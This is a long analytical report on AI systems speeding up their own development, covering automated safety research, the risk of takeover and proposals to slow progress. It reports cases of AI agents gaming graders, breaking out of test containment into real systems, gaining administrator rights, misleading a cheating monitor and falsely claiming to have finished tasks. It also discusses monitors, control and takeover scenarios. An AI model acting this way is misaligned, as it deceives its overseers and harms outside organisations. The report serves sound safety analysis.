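Anthropic has partly handed the job of reading code to AI as well. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is an improvement, because people had missed all of those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have got through.

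AI reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the AI whose work they check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that copies of a model share their parameters and training, which makes their errors more alike than those of different people. They also expect AI to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In their example, an agent writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell what the test is for.

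People would then depend on AI to explain work they could no longer follow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, predicts that large parts of AI development will soon become "extremely hard" for people to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

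The evidence for the bottleneck is good, since Anthropic reports it about its own staff, but there is much weaker evidence that it leads to a loss of control. Most bugs that reviewers miss cause an outage or a wrong answer, and somebody fixes them. In the OpenAI case, an alert did reach the staff on duty, but they misjudged it.

### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Suppose a model that tends to take shortcuts helps build the training tasks for its successor. It writes a grader, the program that scores answers, and the grader gives full marks to some answers that only look right. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the successor learns to take more shortcuts, and it then writes the next set of graders.

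OpenAI found evidence for the middle of this chain. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for hidden files and evaluation code, and some earned rewards this way. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and got a high score. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have made the final model more likely to behave similarly in July. This shows how training can strengthen a fault, but OpenAI doesn't trace the faulty rewards to an earlier model.

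Faults can also spread without any training. Axios reports that in a separate test, a second internal model came across access that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to get administrator rights. Any company whose models work in the same systems for months could have this problem.

As a rough illustration, suppose each generation has a 95% chance of being free of serious new faults. The chance that ten generations in a row are free of them is then about 60%. Shortening each generation from six months to three would cut the time for all ten from five years to two and a half. The calculation assumes that nobody finds and removes a fault along the way, which is more likely at a faster pace.

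Anthropic is less certain about this than about any other part of a future in which AI builds its own successors. It also describes a good outcome, in which well-behaved models find safety methods that people have missed, or stop development if they can't. Neither outcome has happened, and no public study has tracked a fault through several generations of models where each built the next.

### Models used before outsiders know about them

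A company usually has a new model working internally for some time before releasing it, and some models never come out. OpenAI, for example, had built the main model in the July intrusion for research and didn't intend to release it.

Internal models can have weaker safeguards than public ones. After the intrusion, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise other systems during the same evaluation, and found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but they weren't running on these evaluations. The company says its monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That claim may be a little generous, because it is based on the monitors OpenAI had in August,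 after it had studied the incident.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. It said on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency. A misconfigured test can lead a model to attack a real target it mistakes for part of the exercise, so these breaches are weaker evidence of what the models were trying to do. But they show that OpenAI wasn't the only company that failed to contain its tests. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

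Outsiders who investigate such an incident depend on the company for access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune. The agreement left out the message boards that agents had used since May, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, such as which training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, so the company may be using a newer model by the time it ends.

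Many more incidents may be unknown to the public. Way Into AI reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but reported only 27 cases publicly. This is one side's claim, and many of the cases could be trivial.

Internal tests can also stop a release. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That is encouraging, but withholding a model from sale only prevents the risks that come from public use. The company's own staff can still use the model for research unless the company restricts that too, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the model behind the July intrusion.

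### Using AI to speed up safety research

AI can also help with safety research, so developers might test and fix models faster as well as build them faster. Much of safety research concerns alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do alignment research. They chose ten known failures: telling users what they want to hear, complying with prompts that bypass a model's refusals, obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deception, making unsupported claims, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting a badly specified goal, and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score.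 The agents could build on one another's results.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. They took the geometric mean so that agents couldn't neglect one benchmark to do well on another. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the second would give a score of 20%, and no improvement on the second would give zero. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and didn't allow agents to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

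For all ten failures, the leading method improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic describes another experiment with a similar result, which tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using a weak supervisor. AI agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing, though their method didn't carry over cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

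Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this. For three of the seven, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's other abilities. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

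This comparison strongly favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The price difference matters more, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. A safety team could afford to try hundreds of ideas it would never have had time for.

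The most relevant experiment for recursive self-improvement used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet's data came to only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet had optimised its data for this audit's score throughout the 60 hours, so the comparison probably favours the version it trained.

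A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The monitor found no cheating in the winning methods. However, it ran on the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

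### Whether safety work is as easy to check

All of these experiments had a score to aim for, but Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that the most important safety questions don't have one. A developer who wants a model to write better code can measure the result the same day, but can't safely give a model the chance to turn against people to see whether it would. So researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply about what a model would do if it had that chance.

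People are often bad at such judgements, and training can make them harder. If a company trains agents to write research that human reviewers approve of, the agents get better at producing correct work, but also at making incorrect work look correct. The mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Current models already misreport their work when a task is hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

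Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. But if all five work only when the model doesn't realise it is being tested, that chance could be close to 20%. This is a serious problem for automated safety research, because AI could produce a thousand more tests in a week, and they wouldn't help if they relied on the same assumption.

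Chen and colleagues largely agree about the limits. Their agents have no target to optimize for when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The researchers also expect alignment to progress more slowly than capability wherever feedback takes longer to arrive.

Some safety work is easier to check. For example, whether an agent can get out of a closed test system has a clear answer, and OpenAI is using its own models to look for ways out. Researchers can also test a monitor by having a model misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitor catches it. In July, better containment and working monitors might have been enough. AI will probably greatly speed up work on this kind of protection, but predicting what a model would do if nobody could stop it may stay almost as hard as it is now.

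### How likely experts think a takeover is

The most extreme form of losing control is a takeover, in which AI systems make the decisions that people make today and nobody can stop them. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and until 2026 led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, now considers this a near-term danger. In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He also gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development doesn't slow. If nearly all the takeover risk comes from that case, the two figures imply about a 30% chance that a superintelligence built that soon would take over.

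*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces a lecture from earlier that month, in which Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he expects them to take some precautions. He also told the audience that no quantitative model or set of past cases supports any such number, so his estimates are expert opinion rather than measurements.

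Christiano's argument starts from the behaviour seen in the July intrusion. Training produces models that pursue high scores, and on a hard enough task the surest way to get a high score is to take over whatever does the scoring. A much more capable model might then have to keep people from undoing that, which could mean taking control of the company's computers and eventually more. In Wiblin's summary, the intrusion followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take full control.

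Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's alarm, lists several ways Christiano's scenario could end differently. An AI might stop once it gets its reward, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. He suspects that many people who disagree with Christiano doubt that such an incident could become irreversible.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the intrusion, has given a longer timescale. He estimated a roughly 35–40% chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). He gave this estimate in August, before METR's findings about Anthropic, when he thought AI might fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031.

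Other researchers put more hope in gradual progress, a view that Bowkis and colleagues describe and then criticise. The idea is that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, people working with the current one should be able to do the safety research needed for the next. Developers would also learn from failures while they were still small. The July intrusion partly supports this view, because it did limited damage and led OpenAI to add monitoring, isolate its tests better and change how it trains models. But one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the intrusion was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

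The gradual approach works only if researchers can see failures while they are still small. A model that behaved well until it was too capable to stop would give them no such failures to learn from. The steps must also come slowly enough for safety researchers to finish their work on each one.

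## Whether catastrophic risks rise together

Faster AI research could make an attack cheaper for a criminal and also leave a developer less time to test its models. In that case, one cause would raise more than one risk. Saying that catastrophic risks rise together can also mean that one risk makes another worse, or that the total chance of a catastrophe goes up. A shared cause is the easiest of these to show, but it doesn't mean that the total chance is higher.

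### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that over some period there is a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that both happen (0.1 × 0.1) and a 19% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

Suppose two catastrophic risks both depend on how fast AI research goes. Each has an 18% chance in a fast world and a 2% chance in a slow world, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each risk is still 10% on average, but the chance that both happen is 1.64%, nearly two-thirds higher than the 1% it would be if the risks were independent. The chance of at least one falls slightly, from 19% to 18.4%, because the catastrophes happen together more often.

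The chance of at least one catastrophe rises if the fast world becomes more likely or if either world becomes more dangerous. If the chance of the fast world went from 50% to 80%, for example, the total would rise from 18.4% to about 27%.

Bunching still matters to anyone who has to prepare, because emergency services that could handle one disaster might face two. In this example, a catastrophe of one kind would also raise the estimated chance of the other from 10% to 16.4%, because it would be evidence that the world is a fast one.

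The direct effect of one risk on another has to be calculated separately. Suppose catastrophic misuse has a 10% chance of happening, and the chance of losing control is 10% without it but 30% after it, perhaps because the government is in disarray. The chance of both is then 3%, rather than the 1% it would be if misuse had no effect on control, but the chance of at least one is 19% either way. An interaction that begins only after the first catastrophe makes the outcome worse without making a first catastrophe more likely. An interaction can raise the chance of a first catastrophe only if it begins with a smaller event, such as the theft of a model or the shortening of a test.

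### The case for a common cause

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) contains the best-known recent argument that one acceleration would bring several dangers. In it, Chan, Winter and colleagues consider what would happen if AI compressed years of its own progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper doesn't commit their employers to its views.

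Chan and colleagues expect harm in three ways. Dangerous abilities could arrive faster than society can adapt to them. People could lose oversight of research that AI systems do. And the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another could fail, because they work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everybody else.

They also calculate how strong the common cause might be, using Ho and Whitfill's estimates from three areas of AI research. They assume that AI does all the research and that neither compute nor data runs short. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

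This is better read as a scenario than as a forecast, because it relies on Chan and colleagues' optimistic assumption about how much extra research labour speeds up progress. In two of the three research areas, the 90% interval includes values at which progress would slow down instead. The researchers also warn that rapid growth in compute may have inflated the estimates.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a broader common cause of catastrophic risks. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. They treat AI takeover as one of many challenges, because rapid progress across the sciences would bring new dangers along with benefits such as new medicines.

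Their argument requires AI to speed up other sciences as well as its own development. Chan and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would do so quickly. Even an AI better than people at everything might have to wait for experiments, for factories to make specialised materials, and for regulators. If Chan and colleagues are right, dangers that come directly from AI systems could grow much faster than dangers from technologies those systems might one day invent.

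### How one danger can feed another

Theft is the clearest example of these risks interacting. A stolen model runs without its developer's safeguards, which increases the risk of misuse. The risk of losing control may rise too, since nobody may be monitoring the copy. Chan and colleagues worry about AI systems that keep running outside their operators' machines and form networks that are hard to shut down. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype that combines these dangers. It uses openly available models to break into computers, then runs the models on the computers it has taken over.

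Theft could shorten testing too. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival and plans to spend three months testing a new model. If the rival steals enough to cut the lead to one month, finishing the test would leave the company two months behind. The company then has a stronger reason to cut testing short, even if the thief never harms anyone with the model. It might still finish the test, since OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that companies sometimes accept a delay.

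An attack could also disable the people or software that watch over AI systems. Suppose a software monitor and a human reviewer each catch 90% of dangerous actions, independently. Together they miss 1%. If an attack takes the monitor offline, the reviewer alone misses 10%, and probably more while also dealing with the attack. None of the incidents described above began with such an attack.

A company that keeps its best model secret lowers the risk of misuse by outsiders but raises the risk from whoever controls the model, who gains an advantage over everybody else. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with secret access could use AI to persuade key decision-makers and so threaten existing institutions. They also note that spreading AI more widely could help preserve checks on power.

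Suppose open release means a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 3% chance that somebody seizes power, while secrecy lowers the first to 5% and raises the second to 8%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 12.7% with open release and 12.6% with secrecy. The total hardly changes, but the more likely catastrophe to prepare for changes from misuse to a seizure of power. The two risks therefore don't have to rise together, even when both come from the same advance in AI.

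### Whether faster AI raises every catastrophic risk

There is a strong reason to expect AI to raise the risk of engineered pandemics, but the evidence about current models is mixed. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine still has to reach each patient. If infections double every five days, they grow 64-fold during a 30-day delay. Chan and colleagues add that the order of advances matters, because models good at biology might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. For now, skilled groups probably gain more from AI than the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial did.

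AI already makes cyberattacks cheaper and more frequent, but it is less clear whether AI makes a catastrophic attack more likely. Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack in largely digital work, though they accept that slow organisations may hold defenders back. An attack on thousands of poorly maintained systems, such as those that control power supplies, therefore seems more likely to cause a catastrophe than an attack on one well-defended company.

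War between major powers could become more likely if one government expected a rival to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. That government might threaten or carry out an attack before this happened. Attacking would make sense only if it believed both that the lead was about to become decisive and that an attack would remove it.

Those beliefs could be wrong. A government might act on reports that AI research was about to become self-sustaining when the improvement loop was still too weak for that. So the risk of war could rise even if the intelligence explosion never came. But if new methods spread to other countries within months, no state would have a decisive lead for others to fear. The rapid spread that makes misuse easier would then make this kind of war less likely.

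Nuclear escalation depends largely on war. Better AI research could make a war between nuclear powers more likely, even though it doesn't supply any country with enriched uranium. If there is a 4% chance of such a war and a 25% chance that it turns nuclear, the chance of nuclear war is 1%. Doubling the chance of war raises that to 2%, even if the weapons don't change. Adding the nuclear risk to the war risk would be double counting, since every nuclear war in this calculation is also one of the wars. Hacking could raise the 25% as well, for example if a government feared losing its early-warning systems and felt it had to act quickly.

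Faster AI could make it easier to seize power inside a country. Someone who wants to rule by force normally needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and can fail if enough of them refuse. Chan and colleagues argue that a ruler would need fewer people to cooperate if those jobs were automated. Anthropic expects AI to make organisations much more productive even if people continue to direct AI research, and it warns that the same gains could enable authoritarian surveillance of whole populations or propaganda tailored to each person.

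At worst, such a regime might be permanent. According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, Ord calls this a "world in chains", in which a global government uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. He considers it comparable to extinction because it would end humanity's chance of a better future. Faster research raises this risk mainly if a few people or groups keep control of the best systems.

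Natural disasters hardly belong on the list, because AI research doesn't make an asteroid or a large volcanic eruption more likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and others that the chance of a natural event wiping out humanity is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. Even if AI removed this risk, total risk would barely change. Earthquakes and floods are far more common and could do more damage if a cyberattack had already disrupted hospitals, but the attack would be the cause of the extra damage.

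Recursive self-improvement could raise several of the catastrophic risks that people create, by different amounts, but it would not raise every catastrophic risk. It could also lower some of these human-made risks if AI speeds up protection.

### More risk, or the same risk sooner

Even when faster research makes the next few years more dangerous, the total danger over a longer period might stay the same or fall. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks helps explain why. A state risk comes from an ongoing condition, such as living with large nuclear arsenals, and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a transition, such as running a new kind of AI system for the first time.

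If a dangerous condition carries a 0.5% risk each year and lasts 40 years, the total risk is about 18%. Getting through it in 20 years lowers the total to 9.5%. But if the danger comes from five steps that each carry a 4% risk, the total is about 18% whether the steps take 40 years or 20. If hurrying raises the risk of each step to 8%, the total rises to 34%.

AI creates both dangerous states and dangerous steps. One dangerous state is a period when anyone can buy a capable hacking model but many organisations haven't repaired their systems. One dangerous step is training the first model that could resist correction. Faster research could shorten the period of exposure to hacking if it also speeds up the repairs, but it makes the training step more dangerous if developers have less time to prepare.

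*The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, nuclear weapons are easy to make, so preventing their use means controlling an enormous number of people. An AI that let anyone create an equally destructive weapon would have much the same effect.

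His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first left its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world that can't reliably prevent small groups from doing harm, lacks effective global government, and contains people with many different motives.

Drawing balls faster can make catastrophe more likely even if, as a commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggests, it doesn't change the chance that one is black and only brings the same risk forward. The hypothesis makes an exception for a world with institutions that would make a black ball survivable. If those institutions take 30 years to build, drawing a black ball after 20 years is much worse than drawing it after 40.

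Bostrom thinks that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, but these institutions would be dangerous too. The LessWrong essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that this requirement makes political liberty look like a source of danger and strict control look more attractive. A government strong enough to stop every small group from causing a catastrophe might also be able to make its rule permanent.

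### Why faster growth might lower cumulative risk

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that people who care only about long-term survival should often welcome faster technological progress. Their simplest model has only state risk. Each level of technology carries a certain danger per year, and civilisation passes through the levels in order. The danger it endures at each level is

danger per year at that level ÷ speed of progress through it

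Adding this up over all levels gives cumulative risk. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, and so the risk endured there. If advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough, faster progress makes survival more likely. If it never does, a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed of progress, including zero.

In one thought experiment, the world returns to the technology of 1924. Each year might be safer than a year today, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. If the world went back enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

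In a second model, the danger rises with technology at first but might eventually fall, because people spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption becomes worth less to them, and survival becomes worth more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a curve economists use to describe pollution rising and then falling as a country gets richer.

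In their example, the risk today is about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and civilisation has roughly a 65% chance of long-term survival. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points. Even in a model that favours acceleration, the gain is small compared with the remaining 35% risk.

The result also depends on someone spending the money on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that faster growth would raise existential risk in a world run by very advanced AI that does nothing to reduce that risk.

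Another economic analysis, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), considers the case where faster science lengthens a dangerous period instead of shortening it. In its model, a programme that moves science forward by a year also adds a year of exposure to dangerous technology. Better science then lowers overall extinction risk only if it cuts the yearly risk by about 2%, which is roughly the cut needed to offset one extra year on top of fifty.

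### The assumption that decides it

Whether faster technological progress helps depends mostly on whether protection grows with capability or with calendar time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which yearly danger equals the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls as protection improves. This factor drops to a quarter of its starting value after one year and a ninth after two, however fast technology advances. Civilisation may survive if technology grows slowly enough, but survival becomes impossible if it grows too fast.

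The table adds numbers to this example. The danger starts at 10% a year. Technology grows with elapsed time to the power 0.5 in the slow case and 1.5 in the fast case, counting the starting year as 1. In the second row, protection depends on technology instead of the date, using a formula that gives the same result in the slow case.

| Protection improves with | Chance of surviving 100 years, slow technology | Chance of surviving 100 years, fast technology |
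|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 84% | 16% |
| Technology | 84% | 97% |

The danger falls every year in all four cases. When technology advances quickly and protection improves with calendar time, the danger falls too slowly and is still about 1% a year after a century, compared with about 0.01% when technology advances slowly.

Real protection combines software defences, which improve with AI capability, with laws and physical defences, which depend much more on how much time has passed. The improvement loop speeds up software research most directly, so it poorly fits the simpler model, in which all technology accelerates evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state this limitation explicitly.

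Their model with policy also assumes that society adjusts its safety effort immediately and by the right amount. They cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. A delay in passing laws matters little if technology changes over decades, but it could matter a great deal if a year's progress takes five weeks.

Safety research might not keep up even inside AI companies. According to the forum discussion about growth, Yudkowsky has argued that more people can work in parallel on unsafe AI than on safe AI, and that unsafe AI benefits more from extra computing power. If he is right, adding a million AI researchers would leave safety research further behind. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise, but only for safety problems that have a reliable test.

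For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of faster progress on total risk depends on how sharply the danger per year rises with speed. If progress goes twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts half as long, so total risk stays the same if the danger per year doubles. If the danger per year is multiplied by 2.8, total risk rises by about 40%. If it is multiplied by only 1.4, total risk falls by about 30%.

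Good policy can make the favourable result more likely, particularly when one safety measure covers many experiments. Wastewater monitoring can detect outbreaks from any number of laboratories, so its cost doesn't double when the number of experiments does, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI has safety measures of both kinds. One monitoring program can cover thousands of agents, but each new model needs its own tests.

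Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the least risky growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against assuming that a complete halt is safe when dangerous technologies already exist. It doesn't show that the fastest possible AI research is safe, because the least risky growth rate may still be well below what companies can reach.

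In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum user objects that hurrying may be a mistake if the present danger is low and the coming peak is high. If the present carries a 0.1% risk each year and getting past the peak carries a 20% risk, people could wait about 220 years before the waiting became as dangerous as the peak. The delay would help only if they used it to lower the peak, since otherwise they would eventually face both risks.

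### How far the combined danger is overstated

MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Chan and colleagues, want governments to prepare for several dangers at once. Their critics mostly dispute how fast AI would progress or how far defences would lag behind it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of self-improving machines quickly becoming far more intelligent than people relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. He also doubts that humanity is in a brief period of high danger that a safe future will follow. This doubt also weakens the case for optimism about acceleration, because speeding through a dangerous period helps only if the period ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that writers have mostly asserted that the danger is temporary without a strong defence, and they offer their model partly to fill that gap.

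METR's findings are evidence against the view that AI doesn't greatly change the pace of research, but they don't settle Thorstad's doubt about runaway growth. A doubled pace is much less than the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation. But it may be enough to cause trouble for defenders who were only just keeping up, and a war or a stolen model could follow even without an intelligence explosion.

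Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the harm might be limited. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. It could speed up safety research. Better abilities in fields where defence has the advantage might make the world more stable. These possibilities are as uncertain as the dangers, and Chan and colleagues don't assign a probability to either.

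The argument that several catastrophic risks share a cause is stronger than the argument for any particular estimate of the total risk. The shared cause is rapid AI progress, so anyone who doubts that progress will be so fast has reason to lower their estimates of most of the added risks. Doubts about one path to catastrophe affect fewer of those estimates. For instance, if AI turned out to be little help in making biological weapons, the pandemic risk would be smaller, but a company could still lose control of its models and a government could still fear a rival's lead.

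## Proposals to slow or limit AI-driven AI research

If rapid AI progress is a shared cause of several dangers, slowing it should reduce them together. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some of their work, and politicians in Washington and California had drafted rules, but no American law yet limited how fast a company could use AI to improve AI.

### What the companies' own policies require

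Leading AI companies publish safety policies that describe dangerous levels of ability and state what the company will do when a model reaches one. One such threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its recent reports, Anthropic has looked for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

Reaching the threshold wouldn't automatically stop research. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. It now publishes risk reports that explain why it considers the remaining danger acceptable.

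METR's central estimate for October is almost exactly at the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who read METR's report and the policy and thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said so. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much, according to KSL. Anthropic warned investors in its share offering filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, but that isn't a declaration that it has met any threshold.

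Whether Anthropic has met the threshold also depends on whether the threshold covers all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, which is METR's guess, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI caused 44%, which is Tadepalli's figure, it multiplied the pace by only about 1.3. Anthropic could therefore meet a threshold for total acceleration without meeting one for acceleration caused by AI.

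OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model at the "High" level needs strong security, mainly to prevent theft. The "Critical" level means full automation of AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either an AI research scientist better than any human one, or several months in which improvements take a fifth as long as they did in 2024. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

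GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model to be rated "High", according to Way Into AI. OpenAI hasn't declared any model "Critical" for self-improvement. Under the 2025 rules, a company whose research had become four times as fast would still have to protect its models from theft but wouldn't have to slow down.

### The case for pacing

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, citing the recent acceleration and the July intrusion into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

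His plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The essay links to an open letter, also titled "Pacing the Frontier", from employees of leading AI companies.

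Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous agents from models too weak to act as agents. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

### What the pauses stopped

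Companies have stopped particular activities for limited periods, and other work has continued.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment, on its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end date given |
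| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported the September pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. The company released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eight weeks later.

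Anthropic's delay was meant to give it more time to protect the new model's parameters and improve its alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei concedes they will make up for part of the delay.

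That part could be large. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, six more weeks of research make a training run about 13% more efficient. If efficiency grows 45-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration of a doubled pace, six weeks make it 55% more efficient. Training would start late but use better methods, so the model's abilities would be delayed by less than six weeks.

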